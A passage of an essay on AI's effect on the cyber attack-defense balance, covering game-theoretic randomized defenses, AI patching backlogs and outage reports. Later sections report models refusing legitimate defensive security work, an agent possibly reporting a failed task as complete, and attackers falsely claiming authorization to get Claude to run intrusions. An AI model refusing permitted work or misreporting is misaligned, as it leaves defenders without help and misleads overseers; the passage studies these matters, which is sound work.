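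The experiment was a game played on a simulated network of 50 machines. A ransomware attacker won by taking over more than 80% of them, and the defender won by removing the attacker or holding out until the end of the game. On each turn, the defender could scan for compromised machines, make machines harder to attack, or restore them to a clean state, which carried the largest penalty. Some alerts were false alarms. Both sides were programs that learned by trial and error over 3,000 games. One defender trained against an attacker that could see only the machines it controlled and their neighbors. The other, called the pessimist, trained against an attacker that could see everything the defender could.

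In 500 test games for each setting, the pessimist did worse on average than the other defender. It used the heavily penalized restore action in 41.85% of its moves, compared with 33.4%. Galinkin and colleagues conclude that overestimating the attacker's knowledge makes a defender overreact to false alarms. Training the pessimist for longer, up to 10,000 rounds, made its results even worse.

The training method may explain part of this, because the pessimist learned to limit its losses and stopped looking for a way to win. The false alarms in the experiment were also random, so it didn't test an attacker who causes them on purpose. Such an attacker could presumably do more damage, since a defender that restores machines at the slightest alarm would be easy to provoke.

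The result is consistent with the advice to choose rules as if the attacker had already read them. The bank can assume that attackers know about its freeze and make the freeze narrower. The pessimist in the simulation made a similar assumption but reacted more forcefully, which is poor protection when an attacker can exploit the reaction.

### When AI defenders had to keep services running

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) tested how well AI agents repair a system while other AI agents attack it. They ran 23 matches on Hack The Box, a site where people practice hacking. In each match, two teams received identical Linux machines with security flaws. Each team had one agent defending its own machine and another attacking the opponent's, so there were 46 attempts at defense and 46 at attack.

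All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from May 2025. The defending agent had full administrator access to its machine, while the attacking agent started with only the target's address. Each match lasted 15 minutes, and the site took points from teams whose services stopped working. The results depend heavily on what counts as a successful defense:

| Result | Teams out of 46 | Share |
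|---|---|---|
| Attacker got into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender fixed at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender fixed a flaw and kept every service running | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender did both, and nobody got in | 7 | 15.2% |

Defenders fixed a flaw almost twice as often as attackers got in, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.019). When defenders also had to keep every service running, their success rate fell slightly below the attackers', and it fell further when they had to prevent every intrusion as well. Neither of the attackers' leads is statistically significant (p = 0.81 and p = 0.21), but that doesn't show that the sides were equal. For the strictest measure, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 3.6-point lead for the defenders to a 29.7-point lead for the attackers.

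Of the 25 defenders that fixed a flaw, 14 failed to keep everything running. Balassone and colleagues report that the agents often broke services by changing settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login. An agent repairing a trigger could make the same mistake, since most of the repairs above change settings on a working system.

The strictest measure may understate the defenders' success. Attackers failed to get into 33 of the 46 machines, but only seven of these counted as complete defenses, because the measure also required a fix and uninterrupted service. Attackers counted as successful if they got in at all, and only one team gained full control of a machine.

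The experiment had other weaknesses. People had to step in when agents got stuck, and 12 of the 23 matches were draws. Balassone and Mayoral-Vilches work for Alias Robotics, which makes the software that ran the agents, and the paper urges defenders to adopt that software. The agents' instructions also forbade denial-of-service attacks, so no attacker could try to win by provoking the other team into shutting down its own services. The contests therefore give some idea of how often AI defenders break things unprovoked, but not how often an attacker could provoke them into it.

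### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Outside a contest, people still check and install most repairs, and AI has given them far more to do. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May update on the company's program for finding flaws in important software, reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and confirmed 1,587 as real and 1,094 as high or critical. Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and 75 had been patched.

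Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities. Maintainers had patched 97, and 88 of those had a public record or advisory, according to the dashboard text reproduced by Openwall (2026).

Shostack + Friends Blog's *Vulnerability Finding* charts the drop from 23,019 candidate flaws to 88 advisories. The chart shows how much work each step involves, but it exaggerates maintainers' failure to fix flaws. It subtracts the 88 advisories from the 1,094 confirmed serious flaws and labels the other 1,006 unpatched, although the 88 include minor flaws and maintainers had been told about only 530 serious ones. The better figure for serious flaws is 75 patched out of 530, or 14%. The blog also calculates a true-positive rate of 17% by dividing a projected 3,900 serious flaws by all 23,019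 candidates, most of which the model had not rated serious. Reviewers found that 90.6% of the candidates they checked were real.

In May many of the reports were recent, and maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. By November the 90 days had run out for every flaw reported by May 22, and the gap was still large. The dashboard that Anthropic (2026) maintains gives these totals for flaws of every severity:

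| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reports patched | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates, reports increased by 3,491 and patches by 532, so reports arrived more than six times as fast as patches. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by May 22, at least 60% of those flaws still had no known patch more than five months later.

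Some of the reports may not need a patch. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 to maintainers without an independent check. One batch described by the security company VulnCheck contained three false positives, one bug that wasn't a vulnerability, and one confirmed vulnerability. Anthropic may also have missed some patches that maintainers released quietly. Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security) that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details. Anthropic has since published details of some flaws, but most remain secret until their disclosure periods end.

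Companies fixing their own code moved much faster. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool for business customers. According to Shostack's blog, Anthropic didn't say how many vulnerabilities were found, so the share patched is unknown. A bank that wrote its own freeze rule is more like these companies than like a volunteer maintainer, since it can change the rule without waiting for anyone else. A bank that bought its fraud software may have to wait for the vendor.

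### Did hurried patches cause the November 2026 outages?

Fixing flaws quickly has risks. In mid-November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, Apple, several large American banks, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency (NSA). *The Washington Sun* reported that bank executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that rushed fixes for flaws found by AI had caused the outages. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, attributes the report to three unnamed people familiar with private talks and says The Next Web hadn't verified it.

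*A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) offers some further support. It quotes a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, who linked badly installed patches to the bank outages and to the failure of an internal NSA communications system. But the senator's staff may have heard this in the same private talks, so it isn't clearly independent confirmation.

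Officials were more cautious about a common cause. *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages* (Vicens and Anand, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, saw no indication that the outages were related, and that a bank regulator called JPMorgan Chase's "an isolated incident". Another version of the story, *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (The Business Times, 2026), described the causes as unclear and patching as "likely a major factor". The Cato Institute, a think tank, went further than this reporting and stated as fact that patches caused the bank and NSA outages. Hurried patching is a plausible cause, but none of these accounts includes a technical explanation from a bank or the NSA.

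The amount of patching makes the claim easier to believe. Vicens and Anand cite a count of over 1,200 flaws that Microsoft fixed in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. Forlini reports that Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in fixing flaws found by Mythos. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told her that staff couldn't always test every update fully, though he expected the number of patches to peak and then fall.

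Owners may not need to hurry with most of these patches. A researcher at VulnCheck counted 100,000 publicly disclosed flaws in 2026, and attackers were known to have exploited 1,363 of them, about 1.4%. That figure leaves out unnoticed exploitation, and owners can't be sure in advance which flaws attackers will choose.

Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes its outage to a different cause, a hidden defect in servers that handled email traffic. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) quotes a Microsoft executive who said the defect came from an earlier fix. Microsoft had rolled out that fix over several weeks from July, and it had run for more than three months without trouble. On November 12, an automatic system moved traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, onto the email servers while about 14% of their capacity was offline. Servers began to freeze when demand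 in North America peaked.

As servers failed, another automatic response sent their traffic to the ones still working, which overloaded those too. If 100 servers are each 75% busy and 14 fail, the load on the rest rises to about 87%, and if ten more fail, to about 99%. At the worst point, over 80% of the affected servers in North America had stopped responding, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). Microsoft ruled out a cyberattack and the use of AI tools.

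This happened without anyone faking evidence, but an attacker who could overload a few servers might set off the same chain of responses on purpose. Microsoft's load tests had missed the defect because the test machines had fewer processor cores than the newest servers, where the problem was worse. A bank that tests a repaired trigger on a small copy of its system could miss a problem in the same way.

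## What advantage remains when neither side can out-predict the other?

A bank that knows its automatic rules, tests them thoroughly and repairs the worst of them may still not have enough staff to guard them all at once. The optimists' fourth premise is that the attacker's only advantage is skill at modeling the defense. If that were true, AI parity would remove that advantage. A simple game shows how much of an attacker's success would remain without prediction.

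### Twenty responses and fifteen double checks

In this invented game, the bank has 20 automatic responses, such as freezing an account. A reviewer can double-check the evidence before a response takes effect, but the bank has only enough reviewers to cover 15 responses at a time. An attacker picks one response and tries to trigger it. The attempt succeeds only if no reviewer is covering that response.

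An attacker who can predict which five of the bank's 20 responses lack a double check succeeds every time. If the bank could predict the attacker's pick, it would assign a reviewer to that response and the attacker would always fail. If the bank chooses which 15 responses to double-check at random, the attacker succeeds 5/20 = 25% of the time, whichever response it picks. This is a mixed strategy, a plan that chooses among actions at random with set probabilities, so an opponent who knows the plan still can't predict the action.

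By picking at random, the defender removes the 75 percentage points of the attacker's advantage that depended on prediction. The remaining 25 points come from the shortage of reviewers, and the attacker can keep them by picking at random too.

The bank can hold even a much more capable attacker to a 25% success rate without an equally capable AI. It needs only a list of its responses and a random number generator. It shouldn't leave the draw to an employee, because people fall into patterns when they try to choose randomly. A language model may also pick some responses more often than others, and an attacker with the same model could learn which ones.

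The bank also has to keep each draw secret. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) shows that if the attacker sees the current draw before acting, randomizing is no better for the defender than the best fixed arrangement. The delay from a double check could reveal the draw. If the bank draws once each morning, an attacker can get one of its own accounts frozen, note whether the freeze takes effect at once or after ten minutes, and attack someone else that afternoon. Drawing again for every event would prevent this.

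### Repeated attempts and layers of defense

An attacker who can make five attempts, each against a fresh draw, succeeds at least once with probability

1 − 0.75^5 ≈ 76%.

If the bank keeps the same draw throughout, at least one of five attempts on different responses succeeds about 81% of the time. At first, this is only slightly worse for the bank than making a fresh draw for each attempt, but the attacker can then repeat the successful attempt until the bank draws again. With fresh draws, each repeat succeeds only 25% of the time.

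Many real attackers can try more than once. Someone who wants to lock customers out of a website can use throwaway accounts and forged addresses, and a ransomware gang can try five similar companies if any of them will do. The single-attempt game better fits an attacker who controls one account on the bank's fraud list and will lose it after the first failure.

An attack that has to get through three such layers in a row succeeds only 0.25^3 ≈ 1.6% of the time if the layers fail independently. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, by Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a similar break-in, in which the intruder must communicate with a machine without alerting the firewall, install software without alerting the antivirus program, and move data without looking unusual. If all three layers used the same AI model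 and made the same mistakes, the success rate could rise to nearly 25%.

Layers can have the opposite effect on induced responses. The three layers together stop almost every intruder, but an attacker who wants to cause an outage needs a harmful response from only one of them, and succeeds 1 − 0.75^3 ≈ 58% of the time. An owner who adds another automatic layer to keep intruders out may also give an attacker who wants an outage another chance to cause one.

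*Core Collapse* (2026), a paper from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, applies similar arithmetic to break-ins. If an attacker can bypass each layer 10% of the time, three layers stop all but 0.1% of attempts. But if 100 separate paths lead to the same data and each has a 0.1% chance of working, at least one works about 9.5% of the time. The alliance says that its numbers are illustrative and that real paths often share weaknesses.

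### Games in which the defender commits first

Economists call a game in which one player commits to a plan and the other sees it before acting a Stackelberg game, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who described such games in 1934. Committing first can help even though it gives the opponent information. Pita, Jain and colleagues, in *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (2008), illustrate this with the following payoffs, the leader's first:

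| | Follower plays C | Follower plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays A | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays B | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If both players choose at the same time, the leader plays A, which gives the leader more than B whatever the follower does. The follower's best response is C, so the leader gets 2. If the leader commits to B, the follower prefers D and the leader gets 3. If the leader commits to tossing a coin between A and B, the follower still prefers D, which gives the follower 1 on average compared with 0.5 for C, and the leader gets 3.5 on average.

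In 2006, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published the first study of how to compute the best commitment. Later papers, including *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024), extend this work to leaders who can also promise payments that depend on the outcome.

A Stackelberg security game applies the idea to guarding things. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, give the standard definition. The defender has n targets and too few guards to cover them all, and commits to covering target i with probability c_i. The attacker sees these probabilities but not the actual draw, and chooses one target. Its expected payoff from target i is

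c_i × (payoff if covered) + (1 − c_i) × (payoff if uncovered).

In the bank's game, c_i is 0.75, and the payoffs are 0 and 1, which gives 0.25 for every response.

Double-checking every response with equal probability is a poor choice when some do more harm than others. Suppose that inducing the payroll freeze is worth $50,000 to the attacker and inducing any of the other 19 responses is worth $5,000. With equal coverage, the attacker picks the payroll freeze and gains $12,500 on average. If the bank instead double-checks the payroll freeze about 97% of the time and each of the others about 74% of the time, it still needs 15 reviewers. Every response is then worth only about $1,300 on average, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing its target.

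This shows that a defender can remove most of the attacker's advantage in choosing which of the defender's responses to trigger, provided the defender knows what each response is worth to the attacker. That condition is demanding because, in the Stackelberg model, the defender has to know the attacker's payoffs, while the attacker only needs to observe the defender's plan. A bank that didn't realize a competitor would pay for a missed payday would assign the wrong probabilities to its responses.

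The bank may also not know whether the attacker has studied its plan. Korzhyk and colleagues found that this often doesn't matter. In a large class of security games, including any in which each guard covers a single target, the best plan against an attacker who has studied it is also a best response to one who hasn't. The result can fail when the attacker can hit several targets at once, which is a serious limitation here because an AI agent could try to induce all 20 responses in the same minute.

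### Random checkpoints at Los Angeles airport

The best-known use of these games is at Los Angeles International Airport. The airport police didn't have enough officers to watch every road and terminal, and anyone who studied a fixed schedule could plan around it. Before 2007, according to Pita and colleagues, the police alternated checkpoints, so one that was open one day would be closed the next.

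In August 2007 the police began to schedule road checkpoints with ARMOR, a program that computes a mixed strategy and draws a schedule from it, and that November they added dog patrols. In one of the designers' examples, two checkpoints have to cover three roads, and road C is much less valuable than A and B. ARMOR might put the checkpoints on A and B 70% of the time, on A and C 15%, and on B and C 15%. Roads A and B would each have a checkpoint 85% of the time and road C 30% of the time, so an attacker could not safely choose any road, even C.

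In the designers' simulations, weighting the random assignment of dog teams made a large difference. For a Friday schedule, three teams assigned with ARMOR's weights scored 1.37 by the model's own measure, while six teams assigned with equal probabilities scored −1.47.

There is less evidence about actual attackers. The police arrested several people at ARMOR's checkpoints, mostly for trying to bring weapons into the airport, but Pita and colleagues point out that this wasn't a controlled experiment. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) reports that the police seized significantly more guns and drugs after they adopted the program, but that attacks are too rare to measure its effect on them directly. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) describes a larger field test of a related program on the Los Angeles Metro, where the offenses included fare evasion. Airport checkpoints also lack one problem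 of automatic defenses, since a terrorist gains little by getting a car searched. An attacker can gain a lot by triggering an automatic defense, for example one that freezes a payroll.

### What it would cost to randomize an automatic rule

A fixed automatic rule is a commitment without randomness. A website that always locks an account after five wrong passwords has moved first and visibly, but the attacker can predict its every response. A bank that double-checks the same 15 responses every day is predictable in the same way.

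The site would gain little by randomizing the limit itself. If each account locked after anywhere from three to ten wrong passwords, an attacker would need 6.5 guesses on average to lock one, instead of five, and never more than ten. An intruder could still make two guesses on every account without locking any.

The site would become less reliable for everyone else. A customer who mistyped a password three times would be locked out one day and not the next, and the help desk might not be able to reproduce the problem. Testing would take longer too. If a fault appears at only one of the eight possible limits, a tester who draws limits at random needs 23 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

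Randomizing the double check, as the bank does, causes fewer problems because customers still face the same rule and only the delay varies. This is closer to the principle in MITRE's *Cyber Resiliency Design Principles* (2017) that users shouldn't notice the unpredictability.

Accountability is harder. If an attacker freezes a company's payroll on a day when the freeze isn't double-checked, the company will ask why the bank reviewed another customer's freeze and not theirs. The bank could honestly answer that it chose by random draw, but few managers would want to give that answer. The bank could at least record the probabilities and every draw, so that an auditor could confirm that nobody had tampered with them.

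Managers may respond to complaints by insisting on permanent double checks for their most important customers. If they do this for 10 of the 20 responses, only five reviewers are left for the other 10, and an attacker who notices will succeed there 50% of the time. ARMOR's designers faced the same problem, because police officers sometimes had good reasons to force or forbid a checkpoint, but frequent changes could ruin the mixed strategy. ARMOR warned officers when they forced a very unlikely combination or forbade a very likely one, but left the decision to them.

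Double checks also differ from the guards in a security game, where the standard definition assumes that covering a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. A double check that takes ten minutes gives a real thief ten more minutes to move the money. If the bank randomly double-checks 75% of freezes, it blocks 75% of the false ones and delays its response to 75% of the thefts.

### Choosing the victim, the time and the goal

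So far the attacker has had to choose among one bank's responses. Real attackers have more freedom than that, and Lohn collected nine arguments from earlier writers for an advantage to each side:

| Arguments for defenders | Arguments for attackers |
|---|---|
| They decide how their systems are set up | They need only one success |
| They can limit the damage, for instance with backups | They choose the victim |
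| They can watch their own networks | They choose the time |
| They can install as much computing power as they can afford | They choose the goal |
| An attacker must get through every layer | Their targets are easy to find |
| They outnumber attackers and can share what they learn | Defenders have to keep their systems working |
| Attacks take time | Defenders have more bureaucracy |
| Attackers risk retaliation | Defenders repeat the same weakness in many places |
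| Most attacks are illegal | Many systems depend on the same component |

None of the attackers' nine advantages is skill at predicting a defense, so the fourth premise is false as it stands. This doesn't mean that attackers win, because Lohn doesn't tally the advantages on each side, and he calls his judgments about how AI will affect each argument preliminary and uncertain.

The attacker's choice of victim is probably the hardest advantage for a single defender to counter. If nine banks each double-check 15 of their 20 responses at random and a tenth bank checks only five, an attacker who doesn't care which bank it hits will choose the tenth and succeed 75% of the time. The nine careful banks can't prevent this with their own mixed strategies, and the tenth may not know that it is the weakest.

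The Cloud Security Alliance expects AI to make choosing targets much easier, since a model can study thousands of organizations and rank them by how easy they seem to attack. Lohn is less sure that AI adds much, because attackers can already scan the whole internet for weak systems with simple tools. He also thinks that widely available expert AI could reduce the number of easy targets. Small organizations might then become harder to attack than large ones because they have fewer systems to defend.

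Choosing a victim also lets an attacker concentrate its spending. The best results from AI increasingly require a lot of computation, and *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, warns that defenders may not be able to afford that everywhere. If the attacker and the bank each spend $5,000 on the same model, the bank has $250 for each of its 20 responses, while the attacker can spend all of it on one. But defenders can share costs. If 1,000 banks use the same fraud software and each contributes $250, they have $250,000 in total, or $12,500 to examine each of the 20 responses.

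Defenders can counter an attacker's choice of time more easily when both sides know which times matter. Suppose a bank's customers all pay their staff on the same day, and the month has 20 working days. With 15 reviewers, each doing one double check a day, the bank has 300 checks to assign over the month. If it moves shifts so that all 20 responses are double-checked on payday, 280 checks remain for the other 19 days, and the attacker's chance on those days rises only from 25% to about 26%. The bank can't prepare this way for surprises, such as the announcement of a new software flaw. AI agents may help attackers exploit such moments faster, although Lohn suspects that defenders have more to gain from speed because attackers are already fast.

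An attacker can also choose its goal, and Lohn notes that it may wait until it is inside a network and can see which goal is easiest. Changing an automatic defense to block one goal can make another easier to achieve. If a bank slows down its freezes after attackers trigger several maliciously, theft becomes more attractive to an attacker who can either steal or trigger freezes. So the bank has to judge each change by its effect on both kinds of attack.

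### How much does it matter that one success is enough?

The saying that attackers need only one success seems to fit the five-attempt game, in which the attacker fails most of the time but eventually wins. Gaynor objects that the saying treats a system as either secure or insecure, when security is a matter of cost. In Gaynor's view, defenders are winning as long as finding a weakness and exploiting it undetected costs more than the attacker would gain. A company can lower that gain even if it can't stop the attack, for instance by storing passwords in a scrambled form that is hard to reverse.

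The bank's double checks work the same way. A competitor who can predict the draw and would gain $5,000 from a missed payday will spend up to $5,000 to cause one. Against a random draw, the attempt is worth making only if it costs less than $1,250. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) builds this into a game where the defender commits to its spending on testing and incident response, and the attacker sees this spending before deciding how much effort to put into a search. A defender can therefore benefit from spending visibly, although a deterred attacker may move on to the next bank.

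Gaynor also argues that monitoring reverses the saying, because an intruder who can't afford to be noticed has to avoid every mistake. If half of the attacker's failed attempts got it permanently shut out, its chance of ever succeeding would be

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 40%,

however many attempts it had planned. This is well below the 76% for five attempts without consequences.

Lohn adds that one success may not be enough for the attacker either. A spy who wants to stay in a network for a year may have to break in again each time the defender removes them, and an attack that has to happen during a crisis fails if the defender delays it until the crisis is over.

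These objections are stronger for intrusions than for induced responses. An attacker who induces a response may need only one lockout at the right moment, and doesn't have to stay unnoticed afterward. Shutting out the attacker also requires knowing who it is. If the attacker forged someone else's address, the bank will shut out the wrong person, which is another induced response. Monitoring should therefore work best when each attempt makes the attacker lose something it can't fake, such as the account on the fraud list.

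### Who is likely to gain from AI first?

In the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), Nadya Bliss, Paul England and Giovanni Vigna judge that advances in AI are likely to favor attackers in the near term. They argue that AI can reduce the steps and time needed for an attacker's tasks, such as finding flaws, writing code to exploit them and deceiving people. A defender's work is harder to shorten because it involves checking alerts, coordinating several teams and installing repairs without breaking anything.

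Even if neither side predicts better than the other, equally capable AI could favor the attacker by speeding up more of the attacker's work. Suppose an attack and the response to it each take 100 hours of work, and AI does some of that work ten times as fast. If it can speed up 90 hours of the attack but only 30 hours of the response, the attack takes 10 + 9 = 19 hours and the response takes 70 + 3 = 73.

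Bliss and colleagues think that AI could favor defenders in the longer term by letting them test, repair and monitor their systems continuously. Defenders do this work better when they can see their own systems in detail, and an attacker would find that view hard to match. Bliss and colleagues also say that attackers could exploit automated decisions. Their view is an expert judgment, since their publication contains no formal findings and they say there is no accepted way to measure how well AI attacks or defends.

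In the bank's game, AI would help most by taking over the double checks. If it could review all 20 responses perfectly, the attacker's remaining 25% chance of success would disappear. But AI reviewers make mistakes, and the guarded model that Koutidis and colleagues tested missed 5.5% of hostile prompts. If a reviewer missed attacks at that rate, an attacker would have about a 25% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts, the same as for one attempt against the random human checks. The attacker could do better still, because the model's mistakes aren't random. With a copy of the model, the attacker could search privately for evidence that the reviewer accepts every time. The bank would gain more double checks but make prediction useful again. It could reduce this risk by randomly sending some of the AI's decisions to a person.

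In its summary of Lohn's report, CSET expects defenders to gain more than attackers if AI can reliably handle defenders' overwhelming backlog of tasks, and if defenders can keep up with faster discovery of flaws and methods of attack. Defenders could then use their power to impose delays and other friction on anyone using their systems. CSET calls this advantage "far from guaranteed".

Many of those delays would be defenses that an attacker could trigger. One of Lohn's examples is the lockout after too many wrong passwords, which can keep out a customer who never typed a wrong password. He also warns that an attacker who tricks a defensive AI agent could make its changes do more harm than good. A delay is safest when it affects only the person whose behavior triggered it. For instance, holding a large file transfer until someone approves it, another of Lohn's examples, mostly inconveniences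 whoever requested the transfer.

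## What may a defender's AI not do that an attacker's AI can?

Suppose the bank asks an AI model to freeze as many accounts as it can on a copy of the bank's own system. The model may refuse, because an attacker would ask for nearly the same thing. The law may also bar the bank from testing part of the system, customers may suffer if the test reaches the live system, and a manager may have to approve each step. The optimists' fifth premise, that the bank is as free to use its AI as the attacker is, may therefore not hold.

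Of these limits, only the refusals clearly come from the AI's alignment. Most of the others would also apply to a bank that tested its defenses by hand.

| Limit | Who imposes it | Does it remain if the AI never refuses? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | The model's developer | No |
| Law and authorization | Governments, and the owners of other systems | Yes |
| Avoiding damage to live systems | The defender, which owes its customers a working service | Yes |
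| Human approval | The defender or its regulators | Mostly, though an AI that had earned more trust would need less of it |

### Refusals of legitimate work

A defensive refusal occurs when a model refuses a legitimate defensive task because the task resembles an attack. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens, using 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. It tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, all from 2024.

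The models refused 291 of the requests, or 12.2%. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. Refusals were most common for some of the most useful work:

| Task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (tightening a system's settings against attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained any of 11 security-sensitive words, such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of other requests, a ratio of 2.72. This ratio overstates how much vocabulary mattered, because nearly nine in ten refusals were of requests with none of the words. The overall refusal rate of 12.2% implies that only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained any of them, and those requests account for about 37 of the 291 refusals.

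Campbell and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict the refusals. One that used a numerical summary of each request's meaning scored 0.827, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. One that used only the listed words and claims of authorization scored 0.572. Refusals seem to depend on how close a request's meaning is to that of harmful requests, so a defender can't avoid most of them by avoiding a few words.

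The models were more likely to refuse students who said they were authorized. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the competition, the defending team or permission, and 11.6% of the others. When Campbell and colleagues removed these mentions from the same requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. They also report a 50% refusal rate for requests that combined a claim of authorization with a sensitive word, but by the same arithmetic that figure is based on only about ten requests.

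There is some reason to distrust a claim of authorization, because anyone can make one. Suppose a model receives 990 requests from defenders and 10 from attackers, and 6% of the defenders and 60% of the attackers claim to be authorized. About 59 defenders and six attackers then make the claim, so attackers send about 9% of the requests that include it, compared with 1% of all requests. Refusing every request that includes the claim would still turn away about ten defenders for every attacker.

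Attackers do make false claims of this kind. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had posed as a cybersecurity firm testing defenses and tricked Claude into attacking about 30 organizations, according to Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation by itself.

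Campbell and colleagues call their refusal rates upper bounds because the program that counted refusals, by searching for phrases such as "I'm unable to", counted too many. In a check of 200 responses, it labeled 50% as refusals, while three human readers found 35%. The check doesn't show how far to lower the rates, because its sample contained a much higher share of refusals than the full set did.

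No task category covered testing triggers, but one exchange came close. A student asked Llama for a program that would try default passwords on every web application in a network, to train a competition team. Llama refused, then helped when the researchers reworded the request without the team and the try-out. An owner who wants to test a lockout rule needs a very similar program. A person can reword a request after a refusal, but Campbell and colleagues point out that an AI agent working alone may fail, and may report the task as complete.

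### The refusals at Hugging Face

The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that newer models still refuse defensive work. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model that sorted security alerts helped to detect the intrusion. Staff then needed to analyze a long log to find out what the intruder had done and which credentials it had touched.

Hugging Face first sent the log to leading models through their providers' online services. The providers' safeguards blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and ran it on its own machines. With AI agents reading the log, the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and no credentials left the company.

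In its disclosure, Hugging Face didn't say how much time it lost to the refusals. It had staff who could set up a large model during an emergency. One reader asked in the comments whether a much smaller model would be enough for a company without the hardware to run a large one. Hugging Face advised others to choose and check a model before they need it, and said its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

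Switching models also meant accepting a weaker one. Rogin and Frankel, in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*, give GLM-5.2 a score of 51 on a widely used index of AI ability, nine points behind the best closed American model that summer. If an attacker can get the best model to do the work and the defender can't, the two sides no longer have equally capable AI, even if both are paying for the same service.

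A safeguard of this kind is itself an automatic defense that an attacker can trigger, because an intruder writes much of the text in an intrusion log. The refusals at Hugging Face seem to have been accidental, but an intruder could fill a log with alarming text so that the victim's hosted model refuses to read it. A planted document can similarly make a document-search service refuse a harmless question. An owner can easily check for this problem before an attack by giving its model the log of an old one.

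### Checking who is asking

AI companies can reduce refusals of defensive work by verifying the person instead of judging the request. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, announced in February 2026, lets people who verify their identity do more security work with OpenAI's models, and offers more permissive models by invitation to teams that need them. Users must still follow OpenAI's usage policies, and the announcement lists stealing data, making malware, and "destructive or unauthorized testing" among the behavior OpenAI aims to prevent.

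In April OpenAI added more tiers for people who prove they work in defense. The highest tiers get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained for security work. It refuses less often than the standard version and can analyze compiled programs without their source code, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders*, reports that the program was growing to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

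Those numbers are small compared with the number of organizations with something to defend. Hugging Face couldn't use such access when it needed it. On July 21, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI said it had brought the company into the program, according to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*. An owner would do better to apply before an incident.

The ban on destructive testing could also cause problems for someone testing triggers. A test that tries to induce a harmful response does damage if it succeeds, and a monitor might not detect that the damage is confined to a disposable copy. A bank should clear such tests with the provider before running them.

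Vetted access could give defenders an advantage, since attackers would have only the restricted model. Early release gives defenders a temporary advantage, as it did for Mozilla. Both depend on keeping attackers out of approved accounts. Between October 3 and November 5, 2026, Amazon's decoy systems recorded campaigns that searched for credentials to commercial AI models and used the stolen ones to pay for more searches, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026).

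### Open models and the ARTEX attacks

A defender who runs an open-weight model on their own machines needs no provider's permission. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a July letter in which more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. But anyone who downloads an open model can bypass its safeguards, the security researcher Justin Cappos says in the same article, so an attacker can do this as easily as a defender.

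Attackers have used such models through ARTEX, a tool that coordinates AI agents to find and exploit weaknesses in a network. Its author published it in July 2026 for authorized testing and took it down in October because criminals were using it, but copies still circulate. On November 13, the FBI warned that attackers had used ARTEX around the world since at least August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026). In some intrusions, attackers went from choosing a target to holding privileged access in under three hours.

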